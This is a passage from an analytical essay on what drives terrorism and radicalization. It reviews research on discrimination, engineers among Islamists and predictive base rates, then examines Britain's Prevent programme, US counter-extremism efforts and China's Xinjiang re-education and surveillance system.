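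Research on how countries treat minorities has produced different answers about which kind of exclusion best predicts terrorism. In *Types of Minority Discrimination and Terrorism*, Piazza (2012) compared discrimination in political participation, economic status, religion and language, and found that only socioeconomic discrimination consistently predicted attacks. Four years later, he and Seung-Whan Choi found that the share of the population excluded from political power because of ethnicity predicted domestic terrorism better than economic discrimination did, according to Peace Science Digest's *Minority Groups, Political Exclusion and Terrorism*. Depending on which study it relied on, a government would open up either jobs or cabinet posts to minorities.

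*Development, discrimination, and domestic terrorism* argues that terrorism may rise with development before it falls, because the early stages of economic growth unsettle a society and give mistreated minorities more chances to organize. If so, aid could increase attacks for a while even if it eventually reduced them.

### Engineers among violent Islamists

In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) collected details of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 178 whose degree subject they could identify, 78 (44 per cent) had studied engineering, compared with about 18 per cent of male students in their home countries. Engineers were also prominent among Islamist plotters in the West but almost absent from left-wing terrorist groups outside the Muslim world.

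Gambetta and Hertog propose that two causes combine to explain why so many Islamist militants are engineers. One is frustrated ambition. Engineering was a prestigious degree in the Middle East, but from the 1970s there were too few good jobs for graduates. The other is a liking for order and clear answers, which may draw people both to engineering and to strict religious politics. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46 per cent of male engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 11 per cent of male social scientists. This fits the theory, though American academics are very different from Egyptian militants. Gambetta and Hertog reject the explanation that terrorists need engineers to build bombs, since most attacks used simple technology and many of Hamas's engineers were managers.

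Saudi Arabia is the exception to the high share of engineers among militants. Only 2 of the 20 Saudi militants whose field of study is known were engineers, and Saudi engineers could usually find good jobs. This supports the idea that frustrated ambition matters. Yet 15 of the 19 hijackers on 11 September 2001 were Saudis, so good jobs for engineers seem to have affected which Saudis joined rather than whether any did. Restricting engineering degrees would be an absurd response, since almost no engineers become terrorists.

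### From opinions to attacks

*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies of individuals from 20 mostly rich democracies. It separated three things that people often confuse: radical attitudes (thinking violence for a cause is justified), radical intentions (being willing to use it) and radical acts. Fewer than 1 per cent of people with radical views ever act on them, so a programme could change thousands of opinions without preventing an attack.

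Social background, which researchers examine most often, generally had the weakest links with all three outcomes. Psychological factors and those already known from ordinary crime had the strongest. Intentions had a correlation of 0.52 with "identity fusion", a feeling of being one with a group or cause, 0.40 with anger and 0.37 with a sense of discrimination. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 27 per cent for 0.52.) Wolfowicz and colleagues concluded that the links with attitudes and experiences were too weak for programmes aimed at them to reduce the risk much.

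To learn why some extremists become violent, researchers have to compare them with people who share their views but stay peaceful. In 2018 Gary LaFree and colleagues did this with nearly 1,500 American extremists. The violent ones were more likely to have a criminal record, radical friends, a history of mental illness or no steady job. Unemployment may therefore affect whether extremists turn to violence, even if it does little to explain why people adopt extreme views.

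*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tested the 12 strongest correlates of radical intentions against each other in 10,407 people from 40 countries and 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. Three factors stood out in the general population: readiness to find moral excuses for violence, obsessive attachment to a cause, and a sense of discrimination. Knowing which ideology someone supported added little once these were known. Among the prisoners, the link with discrimination was weaker and might have been due to chance.

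These results are less useful for prevention than they look. People who think violence is excusable will be more willing to use it, so the first factor is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. In most of the non-Muslim countries, the participants were supporters of the governing party. Canadians, for example, rated their willingness to attack people who ridiculed or opposed the Liberal Party, an uncommon form of terrorism. Participants also answered only once, so they may have become willing to use violence first and excused it afterward. Bélanger and colleagues acknowledge this last point and call for experiments.

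### Why countries and individuals give different answers

Within countries, people in this study who felt more discriminated against were more willing to use violence. But countries where people felt more discriminated against did not have higher average willingness, and the estimated relationship was slightly negative. These results are compatible because a relationship among people within a country need not hold between country averages.

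Imagine two countries in which people who feel discriminated against are three times as likely as others to become terrorists:

| | Share who feel discriminated against | Terrorists per million of them | Terrorists per million others | Terrorists per million overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free country | 10% | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| Police state | 40% | 6 | 2 | 3.6 |

The police state has four times as much discrimination and less than a third as much terrorism, perhaps because its informers make it dangerous to organize anything. Someone who compared only the countries would conclude that discrimination prevents terrorism, a kind of mistake statisticians call the *ecological fallacy*. A survey within the police state could lead to the reverse mistake. It would correctly show that discrimination matters there, but not how much the informers matter, because everyone in the survey lives with them.

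A government cannot always use a reliable correlate of terrorism to reduce attacks. Most terrorists are young men, but policy cannot quickly change a population's age or sex ratio. Other correlates may be results of extremism, or may share a cause with it. A government should leave some correlates alone, even if changing them would reduce attacks. Piazza (2017), in *The determinants of domestic right-wing terrorism in the USA*, examined American states from 1970 to 2011 and found more right-wing attacks where abortion rates were rising and more women were entering the workforce. An official who cared only about the number of attacks would have a reason to keep women at home. Poverty and the loss of manufacturing jobs, which a government might reasonably try to reduce, were not significant predictors.

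Conversely, a measure can work without addressing any known cause of the motive, as metal detectors did against hijackers.

### Finding ten people in a million

Even with much better predictors than researchers have now, false alarms would far outnumber real attackers, as with the test for members of the apocalyptic residual. If a population of 1,000,000 included 10 future attackers, a test that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 9 attackers and about 10,000 other people. Roughly one flagged person in 1,100 would be an attacker. For even half of the flagged people to be attackers, the test could wrongly flag no more than 9 people in the million.

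A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it were equally accurate, it would reduce the group to about 8 attackers and 100 others, few enough for police to look at individually. But both tests would probably rely on similar signs, such as angry posts or radical friends, and make many of the same mistakes. Current tools are much cruder. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that most don't weight their items by how strongly each predicts radicalization, which can produce many false alarms.

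A security service with a long list of suspects still has to decide whom to watch. Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester in 2017, was one of more than 20,000 people whose cases Britain's security service had closed.

The arithmetic does not rule out targeting, but it limits what officials can fairly do to people on such a list. Offering 10,000 people a conversation or help finding work is defensible even if nearly all of them are harmless, but detaining them is not. The arithmetic does not automatically favour Rose's population strategy either, because a very rare backlash could cancel the benefit without anyone detecting it. A programme for everyone therefore needs to have other benefits that justify it.

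### Attackers without a clear cause

Some attackers do not seem to have a cause, though most of this research assumes that attackers do. In July 2024 a seventeen-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Police found that he had made the poison ricin and owned an al-Qaeda training manual, but prosecutors could not identify a cause he was trying to advance. In January 2025 a pupil killed a girl and then himself at a high school in Nashville. He was Black, and he left writings full of white-supremacist material and praise for earlier attackers.

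In 2025 American prosecutors began to use the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for people who hate society as a whole and want to bring it down through indiscriminate chaos. Many of the cases involve 764, an online network whose members blackmail children into harming themselves. By May of that year the FBI had more than 250 investigations connected with it. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue find that such groups borrow Nazi and satanist imagery but have little interest in a political programme. People who want society to collapse are probably the closest real equivalent to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, although their weapons so far have been knives and guns.

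Theories that explain violence by doctrine fit badly when attackers have hardly any doctrine. Theories of grievance do a little better. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 41 school attackers. About 71 per cent had felt bullied or persecuted, and 78 per cent had thought about or attempted suicide. But these are personal grievances that no political reform would have settled, and they are far too common to identify an attacker. The study found no useful profile. However, in 81 per cent of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning it. A plan that others know about is a much better warning sign than any belief or misfortune, and if a friend reports it, people can act without knowing what caused it.

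Imitation may also be a cause. In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated that each American school shooting led to about 0.2 more, within roughly two weeks on average. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek found no such short-term effect in a 2018 study of mass killings. If Towers and colleagues are right, giving attackers less publicity could prevent some violence without changing anyone's schooling or politics.

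### How terrorist campaigns end

Defenders of work on root causes can reply that this evidence concerns individuals, and that the best evidence comes from whole campaigns. In 2008 Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of the 268 that had ended without splintering, 43 per cent had moved into ordinary politics, often through a settlement with the government. Policing had ended 40 per cent, military force had ended 7 per cent, and the other 10 per cent had won.

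Northern Ireland is probably the best example of a political settlement reducing violence. About 3,500 people died in the conflict. After the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which gave both communities a share of power, political killings became rare, though they did not stop. Nobody had to identify future bombers or work out why one angry young man joined the IRA when his brother did not. The IRA's supporters changed how they pursued a united Ireland, but they did not have to give up that aim, and many still hold it.

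This reply is strong but has limits. The 43 per cent covers only the groups that ended, and the figure falls to about 18 per cent of all 648 groups. Governments also tend to settle with groups whose demands they can meet. Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrow aims were the most likely to settle, while religious groups were much harder to end by any method. A settlement also requires leaders who can make a bargain and get their followers to keep it, which rules out settling with lone attackers and networks like 764.

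It is also hard to predict when fair treatment will reduce violence. Northern Ireland introduced equal voting in local elections in 1969 and took public housing away from biased councils in 1971, but 1972 was the deadliest year of the conflict. Those reforms came alongside internment without trial and the army's killing of unarmed marchers on Bloody Sunday, so they are weak evidence that fair treatment fails. ETA, the Basque separatist group, gave up violence in 2011 without winning independence, more than thirty years after the Basque Country gained autonomy and after heavy losses to the police. Autonomy and policing probably both contributed, but historians cannot test how much each mattered.

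### A study that could settle the question

Experiments are scarce in this field. Wolfowicz and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on media and radicalization and found 4 experimental studies and 49 observational ones. The main obstacle is that attacks are rare. If a programme halved the number of attackers from 10 to 5 per million, a trial would need about 4.7 million people in the programme and 4.7 million outside it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level.

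Only governments could run a trial that large, but they could introduce a reform in stages, as they do with barriers and sales rules. Several countries could agree on one presumed cause, such as discrimination in hiring, and choose by lottery which districts get strict enforcement first. Researchers would survey attitudes and intentions in every district, then use police and court records to count attacks and serious plots for at least ten years, including those by people who had moved away. If discrimination and attacks both fell, this would be good support, at least for that cause, for the premise that motives have causes governments can find and change. If attitudes improved but attacks did not fall, programmes that report only changed attitudes would seem much less useful.

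Because people in the same district tend to be alike, such a trial would need even more than 4.7 million people in each group. Counting all politically motivated violence would reduce the number needed. If such violence were ten times as common as attacks, about 470,000 people in each group might be enough, before adjusting for the similarity within districts. But the researchers would then have to show that whatever reduces street fights and arson also reduces bombings.

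## Programmes against violent extremism and the monitoring of beliefs

Many governments have set up programmes for *countering violent extremism* (CVE) without waiting for a study of that size. CVE means non-military work to stop people from turning to ideological violence. Britain's programme, Prevent, is one of the oldest and probably the most disputed. It has tried to shape motives for more than twenty years, and governments have redrawn its limits several times, so it offers some evidence on whether such programmes work and whether they stay within their original purpose.

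### How Prevent grew

*Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) traces Britain's Prevent programme to 2003, when it dealt only with Islamist terrorism. (Lord Anderson, a barrister who used to review the country's terrorism laws, wrote the paper as interim commissioner for Prevent.) Much of the early local funding went to councils with many Muslim residents, for activities such as youth projects and religious discussion groups.

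In 2011 a new government decided that Prevent had failed to confront the ideology behind terrorism. It extended the programme to all forms of terrorism, including far-right terrorism, and to non-violent extremism. It defined extremism as vocal or active opposition to "fundamental British values" such as democracy and tolerance. This moved Prevent's focus further from violent acts and towards views that many people hold without ever hurting anyone. Anderson mentions people who want an Islamic caliphate but reject violence.

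The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 gave schools, universities, hospitals, councils, prisons and the police a legal duty to consider how to keep people out of terrorism. Under this law, the concert-hall bomber's teachers might have reported him years before he bought any chemicals.

### From a report to a Channel panel

The best-known part of Prevent is Channel, which offers help to individuals. A case goes through five steps:

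1. A teacher, nurse, relative or anyone else who is worried about someone makes a referral to the police.
2. Counter-terrorism police check their records in case they are already investigating the person. A case officer then makes a first assessment, and keeps the case open on reasonable suspicion of a relevant concern, "however minor".
3. The officer gathers more information. If there are no reasonable grounds to think the person vulnerable to terrorist influence, the police close the case and often suggest another service.
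4. Otherwise the case goes to a Channel panel, a monthly meeting of police, teachers, health staff and social workers with a council official in the chair. The panel decides whether to adopt the case.
5. If the person agrees, or a parent agrees for a child, the panel arranges support. This may include therapy, careers advice, help with housing, or a mentor who knows the ideology or theology concerned. Mentoring normally lasts for at least four to six sessions.

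Channel does fairly well on the two tests of acceptable influence suggested earlier, openness and the freedom to refuse. The mentor's purpose is not hidden, and employers' background checks do not show participation. But according to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), the police manage any remaining risk when someone declines, so refusing may prolong police interest in that person.

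The persuasion is voluntary, but the monitoring that comes before it requires no consent. Nobody asks a pupil before reporting him, and the police keep the record for six years after closing the case, or longer if they have a policing reason.

### A record number of referrals

The newest statistics, in the Home Office's *Individuals referred to Prevent* (2026), published on 6 August, cover England and Wales in the year to September 2025. There were 10,293 referrals, the most since records began in 2015 and 39 per cent more than a year earlier. Some news reports gave a lower total, 9,957, because they counted people instead of referrals, as STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* explains.

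Children aged 11 to 15 accounted for 36 per cent of referrals, the largest share of any age group. Officials identified no ideology in 56 per cent of referrals. Another 8 per cent involved a fascination with extreme violence or mass killing, and 3 per cent involved a mixture of ideologies, so about two thirds of referrals had no single clear ideology. The extreme right accounted for 20 per cent and Islamist extremism for 8 per cent.

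Most referrals do not lead to support. *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*, by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives the figures for Channel:

| Stage | Cases | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 10,293 | 100% |
| Discussion by a Channel panel | 2,159 | 21% |
| Adoption by the panel | 1,810 | 18% |
| Consent to support | about 1,010 | 10% |

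Panels adopted only 7 per cent of the cases with no identified ideology. They adopted about 37 per cent of extreme-right cases, judging by the published percentages.

Referrals to Prevent stayed at roughly the same level from 2015 until March 2024, then jumped after the Southport murders of July 2024, when awareness of the programme rose sharply. The record number of referrals should therefore not be treated as a measure of extremism. A researcher told a House of Commons committee that teachers are on high alert and frightened of missing something. Their incentives favour reporting, because a teacher who reports a harmless boy will probably hear no more about it, while one who fails to report a future murderer may have to explain this to a public inquiry.

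### Does the support work?

*Reducing Radicalisation*, published in November 2026 by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, examined Prevent's early-intervention work. The auditors found evidence that Channel has a positive effect on the people it supports, and that the agencies on its panels work well together. They also found that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which makes councils more likely to treat similar people differently. In their view, the Home Office had not done enough to understand or respond to this pressure.

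The auditors declined to give their usual verdict on value for money because it is so hard to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism. As they pointed out, the programme costs little compared with an attack, but this supports Prevent only if it stops attacks at least occasionally.

Channel's successes are as hard to see as those of other preventive measures, while its failures, as Anderson points out, make the news. Officials judge that most people who leave Channel no longer raise concerns about radicalization, but the same officials arranged the support.

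Ali Harbi Ali's case shows how long a fair test would take. His school in London referred him in 2014, and a Channel panel adopted his case. He met a mentor once and hid his real beliefs, and officials let the mentoring lapse. In 2021 he murdered the MP David Amess. A study that followed him for two or three years would have counted him as a success. Anderson thinks that even competent mentoring might not have prevented the murder.

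Comparing people who accept support with those who refuse it would also not show whether the mentoring works. About 44 per cent of adopted cases do not lead to consent. If the people who refuse later commit more violence than those who accept, the mentoring may have worked, or those who accepted may already have been losing interest in violence.

Smaller programmes have done badly in outside evaluations. In 2018 the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, examined 33 projects in places such as schools and youth clubs and found only two of them effective. Many such programmes had reported success rates above 90 per cent in their own evaluations, according to The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes 'ineffective'*. These results concern local projects, not Channel itself, but they are a good reason to distrust self-assessment.

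### What the systematic reviews found

Systematic reviews cover more programmes, though there is surprisingly little for them to review:

- In 2020 Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues looked for evaluations of police programmes that try to reduce extremism by building ties with communities. They found one that met their standards.
- In 2021 Irina Jugl and colleagues pooled nine evaluations of psychological and social programmes. The average effect was half a standard deviation, which is respectable. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical participant ended up less extreme than about 69 per cent of the comparison group.
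- In 2022 Sébastien Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues went through nearly 12,000 documents on prevention programmes and kept 33 studies that contained original data. The results were mixed, and they warned that programmes aimed at one ethnic or religious group can stigmatize it.

The result from Jugl and colleagues is the most encouraging, but the evaluations mostly measured attitudes. Since hardly anyone with radical views acts on them, a programme could produce this result by moderating the views of people who were never going to attack anyone.

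There is better evidence that committed militants can change. David Webber and colleagues studied 601 former members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army that lost Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009, while the government held them in rehabilitation centres. Over a year, those who received the full programme of education, job training and counselling became less extreme than those who received very little. The prisoners had reason to tell their captors what they wanted to hear, and their cause had just collapsed. Still, the results probably reflect some real change.

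This evidence gives modest support to the premise that programmes can change people's motives, but almost none to the premise that officials can predict how many attacks those changes will prevent.

### Ideology or violence?

The most important recent argument about Prevent is over whom it should cover. William Shawcross, a former chair of the charity regulator, conducted the Home Office's *Independent Review of Prevent* (2023), which made 34 recommendations. He wanted the programme to return to "first principles" and pay more attention to ideology, especially Islamist ideology. Some figures support his view. Islamists carried out about two thirds of terrorist attacks in Britain between 2018 and 2023, but only 13 per cent of referrals in the year to March 2024 concerned Islamist extremism. Shawcross knew of no British terrorist attack by someone with a mixed or unclear ideology, and he thought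 many referrals of such people had doubtful relevance to terrorism.

The government accepted his recommendations. In *The response to the Independent Review of Prevent*, the Home Office promised better training on ideology, the same threshold for every ideology and a full evaluation of Channel.

Seventeen months after the review, a teenager with no clear ideology committed the Southport murders. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and each time the police closed the case before it reached Channel. Anderson points out that Shawcross's reasoning, applied consistently, would include Ali but exclude the Southport murderer. Anderson recommended that Prevent stay open to people with a fascination for extreme violence. Officials had already asked panels in 2019 to treat an obsession with massacres as a possible warning sign. By 2020–21, 30 per cent of the people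 Channel adopted had a mixed, unstable or unclear ideology.

The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' report* (2026) accepts all of Anderson's recommendations and confirms that a clear ideology is "not mandatory" for a referral. The police can no longer close a repeat referral without approval from a senior officer. The Home Office is also testing ways to find people at risk online before anyone refers them.

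Many children still get no help, though. The Children's Commissioner's *Children referred to the Prevent programme* (2026) analysed 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025. It found that 71 per cent had no clear ideology and 79 per cent did not progress through the programme. When a school made the referral, the police often sent the case straight back, which the Commissioner, Dame Rachel de Souza, calls "a merry-go-round of referral and inaction".

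She wants every child who might commit serious harm to go first to a local child-protection team. The team would bring in counter-terrorism police where necessary and choose between Channel and other help. In October 2026 a senior official at the Department for Education told the public inquiry into the Southport attack that the present arrangements were not working for schools. *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the official called for a wider system to cover children who are fixated on extreme violence but have no ideology.

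There is a strong case for helping these children whether or not they are dangerous, because many are lonely, have been bullied or live in chaotic homes. The case for doing so to prevent murders is much weaker. Schools and others referred 1,136 children at least twice between 2016 and 2025, and almost none of them has killed anyone. A system for every child who might be violent would also be far larger than Prevent. Social workers recorded "socially unacceptable behaviour" in 35,980 assessments in a single year, more than seven times the number of child referrals to Prevent. That label covers many kinds of difficult behaviour, so the figure is only a rough guide to the possible scale.

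The UK government is also planning a measure that would apply at a later stage, a new offence of planning a mass-casualty attack. The existing offence of preparing terrorism requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so it does not cover someone who wants to kill many people without such a cause. The new offence would cover more kinds of harm without requiring anyone to look at earlier signs.

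### Speech and suspicion

Critics say that Prevent makes people afraid to speak, and some evidence supports this. In 2018 the National Union of Students surveyed 578 Muslim students, and a third reported that Prevent had affected them. Of those, 43 per cent felt unable to express their views or be themselves. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the true proportion could be much lower.

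In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that part of the government's guidance to universities on visiting speakers was unlawful because it did not properly balance the risk of extremism against the duty to protect free speech. In 2020 the High Court held that London's police had unlawfully kept data about a boy long after closing his case. He had come to Prevent's attention at eleven. Times Higher Education's *Rise in right-wing extremism drives up counter-terror referrals* (2026) reported that universities' formal referrals had risen by almost half and that more universities were cancelling events over extremist views.

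The evidence from schools is more mixed. Joel Busher and colleagues surveyed and interviewed school and college staff in 2017. They found little sign that the legal duty had stopped teachers from discussing difficult subjects, but many staff worried that it made Muslim pupils feel under suspicion. Because the study relied on staff, it is weak evidence about what pupils have stopped saying.

Amnesty International UK calls Prevent ineffective and discriminatory, and points out that about 80 per cent of referrals turned out not to need Channel. A low adoption rate does not in itself show that a programme fails, since it may still be worth having even if most referrals are unnecessary. But every unnecessary referral involves police officers looking into someone's life. Prevent Watch's *Why the Channel programme linked to the Prevent strategy* quotes a social worker who sat on more than 40 Channel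 panels and could not recall one case that was really about terrorism. The social worker is one anonymous witness chosen by a campaign group, though the complaint that ordinary services could have helped is close to the Children's Commissioner's.

Defenders reply that the critics exaggerate. Anderson thinks that hostile campaigners, academics and UN officials too often rely on each other's reports, and that one of the best-known stories of an absurd referral was highly misleading. He also cites a 2020 survey in which 56 per cent of British Muslims had never heard of Prevent. After a neutral description, 80 per cent of them supported it at least with qualifications, compared with 85 per cent of the wider public. This is good evidence against the claim that most Muslims reject the idea, but people who approve of a description may still not trust the programme with their own children.

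Anderson adds that the statistics do not fit the charge that officials target Muslims, since far more referrals concern the extreme right. But the comparison should account for population. England and Wales have about 3.9 million Muslims and 55.7 million other people. If nearly all the 860 Islamist referrals concerned Muslims, the rate was 22 per 100,000 Muslims, about six times the rate of extreme-right referrals among everyone else, which was fewer than 4 per 100,000.

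Adjusting for population in the same way supports Prevent's defenders when applied to prisoners held for terrorism-related offences. In June 2024, 63 per cent of these prisoners were Islamists and 29 per cent belonged to the extreme right, which makes the Islamist rate about thirty times higher per head. By that measure, Muslims face less suspicion under Prevent than the pattern of convictions would predict. However, convictions partly reflect where the police look, and even if the level of suspicion matched the threat, almost everyone under suspicion would be innocent.

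### The American programmes

The United States started later and never gave teachers a legal duty to report. The Obama administration published a national strategy in August 2011 and later chose Boston, Los Angeles and Minneapolis for trials. Officials spent the next few years drawing up signs for spotting future terrorists. A 2014 guide from the National Counterterrorism Center, which the news site The Intercept published, gave police, teachers and social workers a five-point scale for rating families. The items included expressions of hopelessness, the bond between parents and children, and how strongly people identified with their race, nationality or religion, so the scale would pick out many unhappy or devout families.

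In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked what the strategy had achieved. Agencies had completed 19 of its 44 tasks, were working on 23 and had not started the other two. The auditors could not tell whether the country was better off than in 2011, because the agencies had never agreed on measurable outcomes. They also counted 85 deadly extremist attacks since those of 11 September 2001. Far-right extremists had carried out 62 and Islamists 23, although the early programmes had concentrated on Muslim communities.

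The programmes later widened much as Prevent did. By 2019 the Department of Homeland Security had added "targeted violence", which includes school shootings with no political purpose. In 2025 the second Trump administration cut most of the responsible office's staff and cancelled many of its grants to local groups.

The administration had cut the part of prevention that offered people help, but officials remained interested in beliefs. In September 2025 a presidential memorandum directed federal task forces to investigate networks behind political violence. It listed anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality among the "common threads" of such violence, which gave investigators a broad list of opinions to associate with terrorism.

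### Three kinds of drift

People who complain that Prevent has drifted may mean that it looks at earlier signs, that it reaches more people, or that it covers more kinds of harm. These can happen separately, and each has happened to some extent:

| Drift | Movement outwards | Movement back |
|---|---|---|
| To earlier signs | Non-violent extremism (2011); trials of ways to find people online (2026) | Court ruling on university speakers (2019) |
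| To more people | Legal duty on public bodies (2015); record referrals (2024–25) | Fewer councils with special funding (2020–26) |
| To more kinds of harm | All forms of terrorism (2011); obsession with massacres (2019) | Shawcross's call to return to ideology (2023) |

Shawcross would have Prevent cover fewer kinds of harm but pay more attention to non-violent Islamist ideas, which are an early warning sign. The Children's Commissioner proposes nearly the opposite. Her plan would cover almost any serious violence by a child, but it would take many children out of the counter-terrorism system and pay less attention to their beliefs. Neither change can be described simply as making Prevent bigger or smaller.

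The causes differ as well. The move to earlier signs in 2011 followed from the theory that extremist ideas lead to terrorism even when the people who spread them are peaceful. More people came into the system partly because professionals feared the consequences of missing someone. The extension to violence without ideology came largely in response to attackers who did not fit the existing categories, and the Southport murders gave it much more force. This last change supports the pessimists' prediction that a body judged by its failures will keep asking for exceptions. The history as a whole fits that prediction less well, because referrals stayed level for almost a decade, and for part of that time the government wanted a narrower programme.

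Prevent has clearly shrunk in one respect, its funding for local work. Merrick (2026), in *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils*, reports that 45 councils in priority areas shared £9.5 million in 2020–21, while 27 will share £4.4 million in 2026–27. The Home Office also spent an average of 17 per cent less than its Prevent budget each year. The cut did not narrow the programme's remit, and it came while referrals were rising. If this continues, more people will come under suspicion and each may get less help.

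### What would settle the question

The borderline cases that worry the National Audit Office could provide the best evidence on Channel's effects. When a panel cannot decide whether someone belongs in Channel, a lottery would be a fair way to assign them either a Channel mentor or ordinary help from a council or health service. Everyone would get support, and the police could exclude anyone who seemed an immediate danger before the draw took place.

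Researchers could then compare the two groups' convictions for serious violence over ten years. If 1 per cent of the people given ordinary help were convicted and Channel halved that figure, the trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Panels discuss roughly 2,000 cases a year. If half were borderline, enrolment would take nine or ten years, which is slow but possible. A trial that counted only terrorist offences would take far longer.

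The trial would not measure what monitoring does to the other four fifths, whose cases never reach a panel. To measure that, researchers would have to follow children after the police close their cases and compare them with similar children whom nobody reported. They could ask whether the children still speak openly in class, trust their teachers, and would report a friend who was planning something. The last question matters for safety as well as fairness, because in most school attacks somebody else knew about the plan. If a referral makes even a small number of pupils less willing to report what they know, Prevent could lose more warnings than it gains.

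## Re-education in Xinjiang

China's campaign against attacks in Xinjiang, a north-western region of about 26 million people, became a programme to change what people believed and how they lived. The government faced almost none of the checks that British courts and auditors can apply to Prevent. About 45 per cent of the region's population are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and another 42 per cent are Han, China's largest ethnic group.

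### From attacks to beliefs

The campaign followed several years of serious violence. In July 2009, riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed 197 people by the government's count, which Uyghur groups abroad dispute. In March 2014, attackers stabbed 31 people to death at a railway station in Kunming, in south-western China. That May, five attackers drove two vehicles into a street market in Urumqi and set off explosives, killing 39. The government launched its "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism the same month.

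Officials soon began looking for signs of extremism as well as plans for attacks. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2022), describes a list of 75 such signs that local authorities reportedly started handing out in December 2014. The signs included big beards on young and middle-aged men, suddenly giving up drinking and smoking, and refusing to join in football or singing competitions.

A regional regulation on "de-extremification" followed in 2017 and listed 15 "primary expressions" of extremism. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, these included face-covering gowns, "irregular" beards and names, religious weddings without the legal formalities, rejecting radio and television, and undermining family-planning policy. Having too many children could therefore count as extremism. Chinese law omits the word "violent" from the UN's usual term, "violent extremism".

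In April 2017 the authorities began sending large numbers of people to what they called vocational education and training centres. Regional law did not authorize the centres until October 2018. Some former detainees told OHCHR that, often after months in detention, officials took them in groups to a "court" without lawyers and made them choose their offences from a list of about 75.

### The official case for the centres

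The government defended the centres in white papers published in March and August 2019. The fuller defence, the State Council Information Office's *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang* (2019), makes the upstream argument in nearly its pure form. It argues that terrorism grows out of religious extremism, which spreads most easily among people with little schooling, a weak command of Chinese and few chances of work. It says that punishing terrorists deals only with the symptoms, so a responsible government must also remove the "soil and conditions" in which terrorism grows.

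The white paper also cites a UN plan for preventing violent extremism, which names poverty, unemployment and poor education as background causes and calls on governments to "engage earlier". The government could therefore present the centres as applying UN policy, although that policy also requires such measures to respect human rights.

Officials divided the trainees into three categories:

1. People who had taken part in terrorist or extremist activities too minor to be crimes.
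2. People whose acts had been dangerous but had done no harm, and who had confessed and repented.
3. People who had served prison sentences for terrorism or extremism but whom officials still considered a threat.

The trainees studied Chinese, the law, and trades such as hairdressing and car repair, along with "deradicalization". The government maintained that they could go home regularly and that nobody tried to change their religion. But it also credited the centres with changing the trainees' "mentalities" and helping them give up "outdated conventions and customs". It wanted them to adapt their food, clothing, weddings and funerals to modern society. A year later, a white paper on employment linked poverty in southern Xinjiang to "outdated ideas" that extremists had encouraged (China Daily, 2020).

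The government's main evidence of success was that Xinjiang had gone nearly three years without a terrorist attack. This claim depends partly on what counts as a terrorist attack. In February 2017 local officials reported that three men with knives had killed five people in Pishan county, and the government evidently did not count this as terrorism.

Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence that re-education works. The last attack on the government's own list was in December 2016, before the mass referrals began. By then police were also setting up checkpoints across the region and recalling passports. Locking up a large share of the adult population would probably prevent some attacks for as long as it lasted, even if it changed no one's mind.

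### How everyday conduct became a sign of risk

The police used a computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to choose whom to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) was the first to describe it in detail. The system collected data from street cameras, checkpoints and devices that identify nearby phones, and combined them with health, banking and legal records. Officials who visited people's homes added more, such as how often someone prayed and whether they had been abroad. The platform then sent lists of names to local officials, who were supposed to follow up the same day. Some of the people listed were sent to a re-education centre.

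A police researcher explained how a data platform in one Xinjiang county was meant to work. If someone who usually bought 5 kilograms of fertiliser bought 15, an officer would visit, ask what it was for, and lower the alert if there was no problem. Fertiliser can be used to make bombs, so this is a fairly ordinary check on the means of attack.

Most of the signs the IJOP used had much less to do with violence. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes a reverse-engineered 2017 copy of the app that connected officials to the platform. The app treated people as suspicious if they used more electricity than normal, seldom talked to their neighbours, often avoided using their front door, or used any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. It also listed 36 types of people for special attention.

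Much of the system seems to have run on simple rules. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, an official had to investigate.

Officials had strong reasons to act on weak signs. The app scored their performance, and officials the Party thought disloyal could themselves be detained. Two local teams wrote in their work reports that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken".

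In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a bulletin in the China Cables, a set of leaked official documents that journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and put 706 in criminal detention, a ratio of about 22 to 1.

### The reasons given for detention

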